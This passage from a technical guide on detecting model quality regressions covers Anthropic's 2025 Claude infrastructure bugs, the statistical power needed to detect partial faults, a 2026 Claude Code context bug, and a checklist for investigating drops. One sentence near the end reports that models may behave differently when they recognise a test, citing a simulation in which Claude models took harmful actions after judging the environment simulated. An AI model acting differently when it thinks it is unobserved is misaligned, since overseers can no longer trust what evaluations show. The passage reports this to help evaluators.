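A provider can also make a model's answers worse without changing the model. In August and early September 2025, Claude users complained of poor answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes the causes. One bug sent requests to the wrong servers, including 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, on August 31. A wrong setting on some servers corrupted the output of three models. A compiler bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic's status page notice, *Model output quality* (2025), dates one of the Sonnet 4 problems from August 5 to September 4.

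Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its evaluations didn't capture the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

Averaging over all requests makes such faults hard to detect. Suppose a fault lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 60% on the requests it affects. If it affects 16% of requests, the average falls by 3.2 points, and detecting this with 80% power takes about 2,600 questions before the fault and as many during it. If it affects 1%, the average falls by 0.2 points, and each of those counts rises to more than 600,000. But if the provider tests each group of servers separately, about 80 questions per group are enough to detect the full 20-point drop.

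A functional test could have caught the compiler bug without a benchmark, because the bug affected the step that picks out the most probable tokens, and that step has a correct result to check against. InfoQ quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was surprised by the apparent lack of unit tests and by Anthropic's plan to rely more on evaluations. Tests of single components would probably have needed fewer resources and been more sensitive here, although they can't detect faults that arise only when components interact.

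Such a fault caused some of the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026, described earlier. On March 26, Anthropic released a change that was meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program deleted it on every later turn too, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. A benchmark that runs each task without a long break would not trigger this bug. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause.

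These changes didn't affect the API, so customers who tested the model through it would have found nothing wrong. An evaluation of a product has to use the same build and default settings that its users have. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code and to release risky changes gradually.

Customers whose daily tests reveal a shift usually can't tell whether the provider changed the model, its instructions or its servers. They can only report the date and examples of what got worse.

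A model that recognizes a test may also behave better or worse there than in real use. In a simulation by Anthropic, for example, newer Claude models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated.

### What to check after a suspected regression

Teams tend to investigate bad results more thoroughly than good ones. If a team repeats the test after every significant drop and acts only if the drop is significant again, it will catch fewer real regressions. If each test has 80% power, both will detect a real regression only 64% of the time. The team should therefore make the second comparison larger, fix its size in advance, and apply the less demanding checks below to improvements as well. If the drop is in a safety test, the team should hold the candidate back until the checks are finished.

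The following order starts with checks that need no new answers from the model:

1. Compare the records of both evaluations, including the exact model identifier, system prompt, reasoning setting, harness, judge, resource limits and benchmark version.
2. Count the timeouts, crashes, refusals and missing answers for each version, and make sure both attempted the same tasks.
3. Read the answers that changed from right to wrong. Look for changes in format, a new default answer, faulty tests and copied solutions.
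4. Regrade both versions' saved answers with the same judge.
5. Run the baseline and the candidate again in alternating order. If the baseline now scores as low as the candidate, look for a change in the harness or the servers.
6. If the gap remains, change one suspicious setting at a time, such as the memory limit or the harness, and test both versions under each. A gap that appears under only one setting is a regression for the users who have that setting.
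7. Test both versions on new questions that measure the same ability. If the candidate is worse there too, the developer should look for the cause in the model and its training.
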